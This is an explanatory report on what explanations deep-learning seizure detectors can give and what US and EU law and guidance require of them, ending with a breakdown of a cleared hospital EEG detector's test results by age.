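# Explainability requirements for deep-learning seizure detectors in clinics and wearable devices

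## How seizure detectors work and what an explanation of one can be

Epilepsy is a brain disorder marked by a lasting tendency to have seizures, episodes in which nerve cells fire excessively or in abnormal synchrony. About 60 million people have it, and roughly 30% of patients continue to have seizures despite suitable drugs, according to *Seizure Detection Devices* (Baumgartner, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025). Doctors judge a treatment by how often seizures still occur, but patients often cannot report this accurately. In one hospital study cited in the review, patients failed to document 55.5% of their seizures and 85.8% of those that began during sleep. An electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, gives a better count, but a person can need one to two hours to read a day's recording, even from a small two-channel device.

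A seizure detector is a program that marks stretches of a recording as likely seizures, either as they happen or afterwards. Many recent detectors use deep learning. Developers train a network on recordings that experts have already marked, and the training sets the network's many adjustable numbers. Developers don't write the rule the network uses to tell a seizure from a cough, and no one can work it out by reading the numbers. Explainability is the effort to give people who rely on the detector a usable account of its output. What that account should contain depends on the detector's inputs and outputs and on who has to act on the outputs.

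### What an EEG records

EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages from the brain. Most of the signal comes from pyramidal cells, nerve cells that are aligned at right angles to the brain's surface, so their contributions add up when many are active together. Technicians usually place the electrodes by the international 10–20 system, which spaces neighbouring electrodes at 10% or 20% of the distance across the skull. The letter in an electrode's name indicates the region and the number indicates the side, so T7 lies over the left temple and F8 over the right side of the forehead.

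A voltage is a difference between two points, so each channel, or trace on the screen, compares an electrode with something else. The montage is the choice of comparisons. A bipolar montage subtracts each electrode from its neighbour, while a common average montage subtracts the mean of all electrodes. *Seminar in Epileptology*, a teaching review (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), shows its examples in both, and the same seconds of recording can look quite different. In one pattern common in liver and kidney disease, the waves seem to travel from the front of the head to the back in a bipolar montage, but this apparent delay from front to back usually vanishes in a referential one.

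Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for testing detectors, *SzCORE*, that calls for 19 electrodes in a common average montage. A widely used public collection from Boston Children's Hospital contains only bipolar channels, which researchers cannot convert to that format. If a program reports that one channel mattered most, the reader needs to know which montage the program used, because the reader's own screen may show a different one.

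In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, the EEG shows a smooth rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) at the back of the head. A typical focal seizure, which begins in a single region, interrupts the background with a new rhythm, such as a regular 5–9 Hz rhythm over one temple. This rhythm then changes speed or shape and spreads to neighbouring electrodes, which neurologists call evolution. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society, whose terminology is mainly for critically ill patients, counts a pattern as a seizure if it lasts at least ten seconds and has at least two successive changes in frequency, shape or location. A rhythm at electrode T7 that spreads to F7 and then also to P7, further back, would qualify. The society also counts epileptic discharges that average more than 2.5 per second for ten seconds, whether or not they evolve.

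"Ictal" means during a seizure and "interictal" means between seizures. The distinction is less clear than the criteria suggest. Some seizures produce no visible change on scalp EEG, and Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues note that up to 22% of patients with focal epilepsy may show a seizure pattern that looks generalised, as if the seizure involved both halves of the brain from the start.

Many things besides seizures produce rhythms in an EEG. *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* sorts a newborn detector's false detections by cause, including chewing or sucking, breathing, pulse, sweat, a loose electrode, and someone patting the baby. In adults, muscle activity from the jaw and scalp is a frequent cause. Readers mainly distinguish these rhythms from seizures by checking whether they evolve, since breathing and pulse rhythms tend to stay unchanged,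 as *Electrographic monitoring for seizure detection in the neonatal unit* explains. This check is not always enough, because repeated movements and the slow waves of drowsiness or a damaged brain can share a frequency band with a seizure.

### From recording to alarm

*SeizureTransformer* (Wu, Zhao and Yener, 2025) describes a detector that won an international challenge in 2025. The detector is patient-independent, meaning its developers trained it only on recordings from people other than the patients it is used on. Its steps are typical of seizure detectors.

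1. **Cleaning.** Software brings all 19 channels to 256 samples per second, rescales each one, and keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 120 Hz. Two narrow filters take out 1 Hz, which the developers associate with the heartbeat, and 60 Hz, the hum of the American power supply.
2. **Windows.** The program cuts the recording into pieces of 60 seconds, each with 15,360 time points per channel.
3. **Scoring.** The network turns each window into numbers between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more seizure-like. Many detectors give one score for the whole window. This one gives a score for every time point.
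4. **Threshold.** The program keeps the moments that score above a set value, which was 0.8 in the challenge.
5. **Smoothing.** Simple rules delete isolated blips, fill short gaps and discard anything too brief to matter clinically. What remains is a mark with a start and an end.

The order of these steps varies. Ingolfsson, Benatti and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices*, built a detector that first labels each window as seizure or normal and then smooths by a majority vote over its latest labels, so that it can run live. In either order, only the scoring step is opaque, and the other steps are rules that a manufacturer could print on a page. An explanation of the network's score alone would miss that a mark may exist only because smoothing bridged two short runs of high scores, or because the threshold was low.

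Two figures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of expert-marked seizures that the detector finds. The false alarm rate is the number of alarms per hour of recording that match no expert-marked seizure. Both depend on what counts as a match. Dan and colleagues count any overlap between the program's mark and the expert's as a detection, allow the mark to start 30 seconds early or end 60 seconds late, and merge events less than 90 seconds apart. They admit that these settings are somewhat arbitrary.

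They also leave out specificity, the share of seizure-free time that a program correctly labels as seizure-free, because seizures are so rare that almost any program scores well on it. Ingolfsson and colleagues give the arithmetic for a program that judges windows of W seconds:

false alarms per hour = (3600 / W) × (1 − specificity)

With two-second windows there are 1,800 judgements an hour, so a specificity of 99% still means 18 false alarms an hour.

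Lowering a detector's threshold finds more seizures but raises more false alarms. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) describes the 2025 challenge, which asked entrants to mark the onset and duration of seizures in multi-day hospital recordings. The test data were 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. SeizureTransformer found 37% of the seizures with about one false alarm a day. Another entry found 60% with 13 a day, and a third entry found 55% with 37 a day. SeizureTransformer had found 71% on an American test set from the same collection as most of its training data. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Danish recordings differed too much from the training data, because the patients varied in age and wore portable amplifiers that let them walk around the building.

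### Who receives the alarm

In hospital, detectors are usually used in the epilepsy monitoring unit, where patients stay for days or weeks under video and a full set of electrodes. Live detection alerts staff to a seizure in progress, and detection afterwards shortens the time they spend reading the recording. In both cases trained people can look at the trace. In *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system*, commercial software flagged candidate seizures, two epileptologists reviewed each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. Baumgartner and colleagues report sensitivities of 84–93% for recent commercial packages, with 1.7 to 5.5 false alarms per 24 hours. A reader who knows what to look for can dismiss each false alarm in seconds.

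Wearable EEG records patients at home for later reading, using a few electrodes behind the ear, in the ear, in a headband or under the skin. It produces so much data that reading all of it is impractical. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* describes a trial in which a network searches the recording, technicians remove suspected false positives, and the treating doctor receives a weekly report. A technician can correct a false mark, but a seizure that the detector missed goes unseen unless someone returns to the raw recording. *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* reports a 15-month home study of ten patients in which researchers had to search the raw recordings of those in whom the detector performed poorly.

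Wrist devices measure movement, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and often pulse, but not brain activity, and a phone app alerts a caregiver. They work well for tonic-clonic seizures, in which the whole body stiffens and jerks, but miss most other kinds. Ingolfsson and colleagues put the usual tolerable limit at one false alarm a day. The caregiver has no trace to read and isn't trained to read one, but can check an alarm by going to look at the person, which is easy if they are in the same house and hard otherwise.

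### What people mean by an explanation

"Explanation" covers several things that answer different questions. The most familiar is evidence for one alarm. *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* presents heat maps over individual EEG clips to show which parts most influenced the network, along with the network's score before, during and after each clip. Such a heat map is an attribution map, which scores each channel, moment or frequency band for its share in the output. Methods differ in how they calculate that score. The map is also a post-hoc explanation, because a separate method produces it after the network is finished. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose own calculation is the explanation. One design compares each new stretch of EEG with stored real samples, called prototypes, and shows the reader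 the closest ones.

A description of general behaviour concerns the detector as a whole. In *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, Saab, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested a network on clips that contained abnormal patterns other than seizures. It raised false alarms on 27% of them, against 8% of seizure-free clips overall. The researchers attributed this to the training labels, which distinguished only seizure from non-seizure and so grouped abnormal slowing with healthy activity. When they trained the network to recognise 25 other features as well, such as spikes, slowing and movement, the overall false-alarm rate fell to 2%. A heat map of a single alarm would not have revealed the 27% rate. A reader who knows about it has good reason to be wary when the detector flags a patient with abnormal slowing.

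Documentation describes where a detector comes from and how it performed in tests. Dan and colleagues recommend a model card, a short standard document that lists the model's design, software, data, measures and results. For SeizureTransformer, the data entry would include 910 hours of recordings from 579 people at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia and 128 hours from 14 people in Siena. A doctor who mostly treats infants would also want to know the ages of the people recorded.

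The last kind is a statement of confidence, usually the network's score shown as a percentage. The score can be much higher than the share of alarms that are right, though people readily take a score of 0.8 to mean four in five. In the challenge, SeizureTransformer marked only moments that scored above 0.8, and its precision, the share of marks that matched a real seizure, was 0.45. Part of the gap probably comes from the training data. Wu and colleagues balanced their training set so that about a third of the windows contained seizure activity, whereas in a real recording the share is tiny. A network trained this way will tend to overestimate the likelihood of a seizure on the ward. Its score is usable as a statement of confidence only after someone has checked how often alarms with that score are right in patients like the one being monitored.

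### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation's fidelity is how well it matches what the model computed. Its plausibility is how well it matches what an expert would expect, whether or not the model worked that way. An explanation can be plausible but have low fidelity, and its reader then has no way to notice the failure. Much of the literature calls fidelity "faithfulness", including *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software that clearly sets out the distinction between fidelity and plausibility.

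Suppose that a patient's seizures begin in the left temporal lobe and cause chewing movements. During a seizure, channel T7 records a 6 Hz rhythm from the brain, overlaid with fast bursts from the jaw muscles. Suppose also that the detector's score depends almost entirely on the bursts, because the two usually occurred together in its training recordings. An attribution map that highlights the 6 Hz rhythm would satisfy a neurologist, so it is plausible, but it has low fidelity. A map that highlights the muscle bursts would look wrong to the same neurologist, even though it is accurate. Only from this map could ward staff learn that the detector may give false alarms when the patient eats.

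The example is invented, but real recordings do mix sources this way. A map that highlights T7 for those ten seconds would not show which of the two signals the detector relied on. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) addresses this by separating a 19-channel seizure recording into 19 statistical components, which ideally isolate brain activity from muscle and electrical noise, and then scoring the components instead of the channels.

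Researchers can easily mistake an explanation's plausibility for fidelity to the network. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a network that finds spikes, the brief sharp waves that occur between seizures, in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. The researchers' maps highlighted signal peaks on adjacent channels, as clinical knowledge would predict, and they concluded that the network had learned the correct features. This uses a judgement of plausibility in place of a test of fidelity. The maps of false detections also highlighted spike-like shapes, so a map could look convincing even when the network was wrong.

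Other researchers distinguish an explanation's agreement with expert knowledge from its faithfulness to the model. *Beyond Local Inspection*, a 2026 study of heart recordings, measured how far attribution maps agreed with the regions that diagnostic guidelines name, and stated that this agreement does not show that any map is faithful to the model. The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who trusts a persuasive but inaccurate explanation of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend, and suggests that this may be worse than any other combination of persuasiveness and accuracy.

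### Why prediction is a different problem

Seizure prediction tries to warn of a seizure before it begins. It overlaps slightly with detection, because detectors often pick up subtle changes shortly before the onset marked by an expert. The 30-second allowance in SzCORE exists partly for that reason. Beyond that margin, the two tasks are distinct. Wang, Yuan and Jing (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management*, describe predictive programs as looking for patterns "imperceptible to humans". Some of these patterns may be specific to one person. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of artificial intelligence technology in epilepsy*, describe prediction models trained on a single patient's recordings as accurate but hard to transfer to anyone else.

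When a program detects a seizure, an expert can check whether the attribution map is plausible by comparing it with the evolving rhythm on the screen. This check isn't possible for a predicted seizure, because the trace beforehand looks ordinary even to an expert. For predictions, only the map's fidelity and the program's record of correct warnings can be tested.

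## What laws and regulators' guidance require

American and European law both require the manufacturer of a seizure detector to supply a good deal of information about the device, and under both, a competent person should be able to check the events it marks. Neither clearly requires the manufacturer to give reasons for individual alarms, although a few European provisions come close. Papers on explainable EEG software often justify the work by saying that regulators demand it, which is only partly true. For example, Barnett and colleagues, who built an EEG classifier that shows its reader similar stored recordings, attribute such a demand in their preprint to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

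The texts also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding. The recitals of an EU law, the numbered paragraphs before its articles, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking, and "should" in it means a recommendation. A manufacturer may take another approach but usually has to persuade the FDA that it is as good.

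### Why a seizure detector is a medical device in the United States

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some software that supports doctors' decisions out of that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the exemption, which software earns only by meeting all four of these conditions:

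1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

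A seizure detector fails condition 1 of the FDA's exemption for clinical decision support software because it analyzes a pattern. The FDA counts repeated or sequential measurements as a pattern, and its examples of regulated software include programs that look for abnormal rhythms in a heart recording. An EEG is a similar recording of the brain. The January 2026 text added that isolated readings, such as routine vital signs, generally do not make a pattern, while continuous or streaming measurement indicates a signal acquisition system. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this as a clarification rather than a real change. Either way, software that analyzes hours of EEG is clearly regulated.

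The FDA also treats software for wrist devices as a medical device. One of its examples is software that analyses sweating, heart rate, eye movement and breathing from wearable products to detect a heart attack or a narcolepsy episode. Software that advises patients or caregivers instead of professionals is also a device, whatever data it uses.

Condition 4 is a test for exemption from regulation, though it is probably where the belief that the FDA requires explanations comes from. A detector that analyses EEG cannot become exempt by providing good explanations. The condition also doesn't keep an unexplained detector off the market, because a manufacturer can still ask the FDA to clear it as a device.

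The guidance is still useful as the FDA's fullest account of what a doctor needs in order to check software. The agency recommends that the manufacturer state the program's purpose, intended users and intended patients, and identify the input data and their required quality. The manufacturer should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, with enough about the data for doctors to judge whether their patients resemble the people in it. The FDA also recommends that each output come with relevant information about the patient and a note of anything missing or corrupted in the input.

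In one example, the FDA goes further and demands the reasons behind a single output. The example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails condition 4 because the manufacturer does not properly disclose the inputs, gives no details on whether the training and test data were independent, and tells the doctor nothing about the key variables that influenced the recommendation. For an EEG program, something like an attribution map or a list of measured features might meet this last demand. The FDA makes it only of software whose manufacturer wants to keep it outside device law.

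The FDA also considers condition 4 impossible to meet for urgent tasks, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which grows when time is short. By that reasoning, an explanation shown with a live alarm on a ward will help less than the same explanation shown with a mark that a technician reads the next morning.

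The FDA lists this guidance as final. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January and differs from it only by a minor correction.

### The two American rules for seizure detectors

EEG software comes under 21 CFR 882.1400, the federal rule for the electroencephalograph. The rule, which dates from 1979, identifies the device by its electrodes on the head and places it in class II, the middle of three risk classes (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). It has no provisions on software, accuracy or explanation.

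The FDA divides the devices under each rule into narrower categories. The relevant one, *Automatic event detection software for full-montage electroencephalograph*, covers programs that mark spikes, seizures and seizure-like events to help people review long recordings. Its definition ends with "All output subject to verification by qualified user". Manufacturers bring a program to market in this category by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

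Verification in this sense depends on the trace. A neurologist who looks at ten marked seconds and recognises chewing has verified the output without an explanation of how the network produced it. This is a sensible safeguard against false alarms but does little about missed seizures, which the detector does not mark. The definition also does not specify what the manufacturer must show the reader next to the mark.

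Wrist devices have a rule of their own, the eCFR's *Non-electroencephalogram (EEG) physiological signal based seizure monitoring system*, or 21 CFR 882.1580, which the FDA issued in October 2017. It covers noninvasive prescription devices that collect signals other than EEG. The FDA's *Physiological signal based seizure monitoring system*, the matching category, excludes seizure prediction and describes the device as unsuitable for use as the only seizure monitor. These devices are also in class II, but here the rule itself sets out special controls, conditions that every device of the type must meet:

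- **Software documents.** The manufacturer must describe the software in detail, including any proprietary algorithm, in its requirements and design specifications. These documents are for the FDA, and the rule does not oblige the manufacturer to show them to users.
- **Clinical testing.** Tests must cover the intended patients and setting, and must report a false alarm rate and positive percent agreement, which has the same formula as sensitivity.
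- **Training.** Users must learn how to use the device properly and what can disturb its signals.
- **Labelling.** Professionals and caregivers must each receive a detailed summary of the clinical tests, including adverse events, along with advice on proper use and instructions for setting the device's threshold.

The threshold instructions are the closest the rule comes to requiring an explanation of why the device raises an alarm, but they don't tell a parent whether shaking, sweating or a fast pulse pushed the score over the threshold. The rule also has no equivalent of the qualified user. American law thus guarantees more written information to users who have no trace to read, and relies on expert checking for users who do.

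### FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers applications to sell them and their management afterwards. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the training and test data, and performance in relevant groups of patients. It also recommends that the labelling state for users that the device uses AI, what inputs it takes and its known limitations. The draft includes an example model card, and Dan and colleagues recommend model cards for seizure detectors.

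The FDA guidance is still a draft almost two years later. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, the second tier of priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. Until it is final, manufacturers can treat it only as a preview of what reviewers are likely to look for.

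In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning, which are also non-binding. The principles define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic", where logic means how the device reached a result. The words "when available" imply that some devices will not have this explanation.

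#### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer may retrain a detector's network on new recordings after a hospital buys the device. A significant change ordinarily requires a new application to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, federal law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which allows the manufacturer to make the changes listed in the plan without a new application.

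Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024, and the final text added a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025. In fiscal 2026, the FDA intended to finalise separate guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general.

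The guidance allows these plans to cover local changes, which adapt a device to one hospital or patient, as well as changes that reach every user. A manufacturer could obtain permission in advance to tune a detector to an individual's seizures, provided that the protocol shows how it will test each adaptation. Any explanation or accuracy figure applies to a particular version of the detector, and an update may also change behaviour that a doctor has learned to expect, such as reacting to chewing. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has an authorised plan, and update the labelling as they carry out changes.

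### European medical device law

The main European Union law on medical devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. It puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could do serious harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa or higher. A seizure detector will therefore normally be in one of these classes, which means that a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess it before the manufacturer can sell it.

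The Regulation's information requirements resemble the American ones. Instructions for use must state the device's intended purpose, intended patients and users, performance and remaining risks. The Regulation does not require an explanation of how software reached a result.

It is more specific about lay users. The manufacturer must reduce the risk that they misinterpret the results. Where appropriate, the device must also let them verify that it will work as intended at the time of use, and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. For a wristband, this might mean a light that confirms skin contact and a warning when the phone loses its connection. If there was no alarm, a parent could then trust that the device had detected nothing, though it could still have missed a seizure.

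### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that is itself an AI system, or that contains one as a safety component, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. This rule covers most seizure detectors. A neural network inside a wristband should qualify as a safety component under the definition the EU adopted in 2026, because it is meant to summon help and so reduce a risk to health.

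In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published the official guidance on how the two laws fit together, as a set of questions and answers. Under this guidance, the laws are complementary, so a manufacturer must meet both but may keep a single set of technical documents and a single quality management system. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher medical device class. The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, which require the European Commission to publish further guidelines on avoiding duplication by 1 August 2027.

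#### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. They had been due a year earlier, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development. So no harmonised standard yet specifies what transparency means for an EEG program.

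A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a detector model before August 2028 may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The original Act's preamble equates such a change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the manufacturer did not plan for at the first assessment and that affects compliance. Retraining the network could qualify, but nobody has tested this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these may include detectors sold to public hospitals.

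Providers (manufacturers) and deployers (organisations, such as hospitals, that use a system professionally) must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which no longer implies any guaranteed level of knowledge.

#### Article 13, information for users

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and any changes to the system that the provider determined in advance. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training data. For a seizure detector, that could mean separate performance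 figures for infants, or for patients whose EEG is abnormally slow between seizures.

The same list includes, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Lawyers who read the article broadly can argue from its purpose clause that a deployer cannot interpret a score of 0.9 without some idea of what produced it. They can also cite the Act's preamble, which gives the opacity of AI systems as a reason for the transparency rules. Lawyers who read it narrowly can argue that "where applicable" presupposes that some lawful systems have no such ability, so the provider must describe an explanation tool if there is one but need not build one.

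The narrow reading fits the wording better. It also fits EEG practice, since a neurologist can interpret a detector's mark by reading the trace. The broad reading is stronger where the deployer has little other information, as in a care home that receives alarms from residents' wristbands.

Article 13 does not directly cover families, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The parent of a child with a wristband must therefore rely on the medical device rules for lay users.

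#### Article 14, human oversight

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Like Article 13, Article 14 does not require anyone to supply a particular tool. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

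When a detector's marks appear on an EEG screen, good viewing software probably meets most of Article 14's requirements. Making users aware of the detector's limitations, such as a tendency to raise false alarms on abnormal slowing, is harder because the software does not show them.

#### Article 86, the right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

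The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring, credit and border control. Medical devices come under Annex I, so a patient whose doctor changes a drug dose after reading a detector's weekly report has no claim to an explanation under this article. A detector might be covered if a hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first, because Annex III includes emergency triage systems.

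The 2026 amendments did not change Article 86 of the EU AI Act, so its right to an explanation has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, and until then it is unclear whether the right covers any system. Even where it applies, the hospital could meet it without an attribution map, by saying that software flagged a recording, that a neurologist confirmed the seizure and that the dose went up for that reason.

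#### Possible exemptions

These duties may be narrowed before they take effect. The European Union's amendments to the AI Act direct the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Articles 13 and 14, because a sector's own law already gives equal or better protection. The duty to provide general performance information looks like a candidate, since the Medical Device Regulation already has one. Limiting the provisions on interpreting outputs would be harder to justify, because the Regulation has nothing comparable for professional users.

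The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would make a larger change by moving medical devices to the part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The 2026 amendments moved machinery there but not medical devices. If the proposal becomes law in that form, makers of seizure detectors will have to meet the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 only to the extent that legislators write similar duties into medical device law.

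### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR applies to whoever controls the processing of personal data, often a hospital or the company behind an app. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for health data, and when one applies, the person must have safeguards such as human review. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Only recital 71, which is not legally binding, mentions an explanation of a particular decision.

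In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice gave these articles more force in a case about an automated credit check. It held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling supports a right to reasons for a single output, and to that extent the claim EEG papers make about the GDPR is correct.

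This applies only to solely automated decisions, so it does not cover a neurologist who reviews the software's marks and then decides on treatment. In 2023, though, the same court held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A similar argument might apply to home EEG, where technicians check the stretches the software marks but possibly nobody looks at the rest. If a doctor then reduces a drug because the report shows no seizures, the software alone has determined which stretches counted as seizure-free. No court has ruled on such a case, and a doctor who also considers the patient's account is probably deciding independently.

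### The duties compared

The table sorts these provisions, as they stand in December 2026, by what they give the user or patient. "None" means the text has no provision of that kind.

| Text and status | Who owes it to whom | Information about the device | Means to check an output | Reasons for a single output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule and category for EEG software (in force) | Manufacturer to professional reader | None | A qualified user verifies all output | None |
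| US rule for non-EEG monitors (in force) | Manufacturer to professionals and caregivers | Test results, false alarm rate, threshold instructions, training | None | None |
| FDA decision-support guidance (final; exempts software that is not a device) | Manufacturer to professionals | Purpose, inputs, development, testing | Patient-specific information, notes on missing or corrupted data | Key variables behind a recommendation |
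| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices (draft) | Manufacturer to FDA and users | Model, data, performance, limitations | No binding duty | No binding duty |
| Transparency principles of 2024 (not binding) | Manufacturer to users and patients | Intended use, development, performance | No binding duty | Logic, "when available" |
| Medical Device Regulation (in force) | Manufacturer to users | Purpose, patient groups, performance, risks | For lay users, a check that the device is working | None |
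| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 August 2028) | Manufacturer to hospital or other professional user | Accuracy, risks, performance for groups, training data | Information for interpreting output | Only "where applicable" |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 August 2028) | Manufacturer to the people overseeing the system | Capacities and limitations | Ability to interpret, disregard or override | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 (since 2 August 2026; Annex III systems only) | Hospital to patient | None | None | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision; most seizure detectors fall outside |
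| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 (in force; solely automated decisions) | Data controller to patient | Logic involved and likely consequences | Human review on request | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data |

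## What cleared seizure detectors had to show

Most seizure detectors reach the American market through a 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer claims substantial equivalence to an older device, called the predicate. The FDA publishes part of the file for each device it clears, usually its letter, the indications for use, and the manufacturer's summary. These documents are the best public evidence of what the FDA accepts in practice.

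Of six recent files for EEG software from three manufacturers, five report accuracy, some in great detail. None reports a test of an explanation for individual alarms or an experiment comparing readers with and without the software. The six are only a sample, since the FDA's category for event-marking EEG software had 41 cleared devices by November 2025.

### Ceribell's 2025 clearance

Ceribell makes a headband EEG for hospitals. In April 2025 the FDA cleared a new version of its detector for patients aged one and over. The file (FDA, 2025; K241589) is the most useful of the six because it breaks the results down by age.

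The software marks possible seizures in the recording and notifies staff when seizure burden, the percentage of a recent stretch of recording that it classifies as seizure, is high enough. A notification reads "Frequent" from 10%, "Abundant" from 50% and "Continuous" from 90%. Ceribell's previous version calculated burden over the latest five minutes, so 10% meant 30 seconds of seizure activity. Notifications can arrive several minutes after a seizure begins, and the indications for use warn that they cannot replace a trained expert watching the trace. The summary describes no display showing staff why the software classified activity as seizure.

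Ceribell tested its software on recordings from 1,701 patients in acute care hospitals, without excluding anyone. Three neurologists with specialist training reviewed the recordings without seeing the software's output, and an event counted as a seizure if two of the three agreed. Ceribell had not used any of the recordings to train the software.

Ceribell then calculated positive percent agreement, the counterpart of sensitivity, and the false alarm rate. The pass marks applied to the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the test data. Agreement had to be at least 70% at its lower bound, and false alarms could be at most 0.446 an hour at their upper bound. The software passed in every group:

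| Seizure burden | Age | Episodes | Agreement (lower bound) | False alarms per hour (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 1–11 | 129 | 96.1% (88.4%) | 0.270 (0.299) |
| | 12–17 | 77 | 87.0% (73.2%) | 0.214 (0.239) |
| | 18+ | 140 | 95.7% (91.3%) | 0.134 (0.145) |
| | All | 346 | 93.9% (90.0%) | 0.176 (0.186) |
| 50% or more | 1–11 | 60 | 96.7% (87.5%) | 0.156 (0.177) |
| | 12–17 | 22 | 95.5% (73.3%) | 0.092 (0.108) |
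| | 18+ | 61 | 96.7% (88.4%) | 0.055 (0.062) |
| | All | 143 | 96.5% (92.1%) | 0.082 (0.089) |
| 90% or more | 1–11 | 27 | 92.6% (76.0%) | 0.084 (0.101) |
| | 12–17 | 10 | 100% (100%) | 0.040 (0.051) |
| | 18+ | 31 | 93.6% (78.3%) | 0.025 (0.030) |
| | All | 68 | 94.1% (85.5%) | 0.040 (0.044) |

Children under 12 had about twice as many false alarms as adults at the lowest burden threshold, and more than three times as many at the highest. Staff on a children's ward would want to know this and can find it in the published table.

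The pass for adolescents is weaker than it looks. The software found all ten continuous episodes, and Ceribell gave the confidence interval as 100% to 100%, but finding ten out of ten cannot show that a detector never misses. In a later file, for infants, Ceribell used an exact formula for perfect scores. For ten out of ten, that formula gives a lower bound of about 69%, just under the pass mark.

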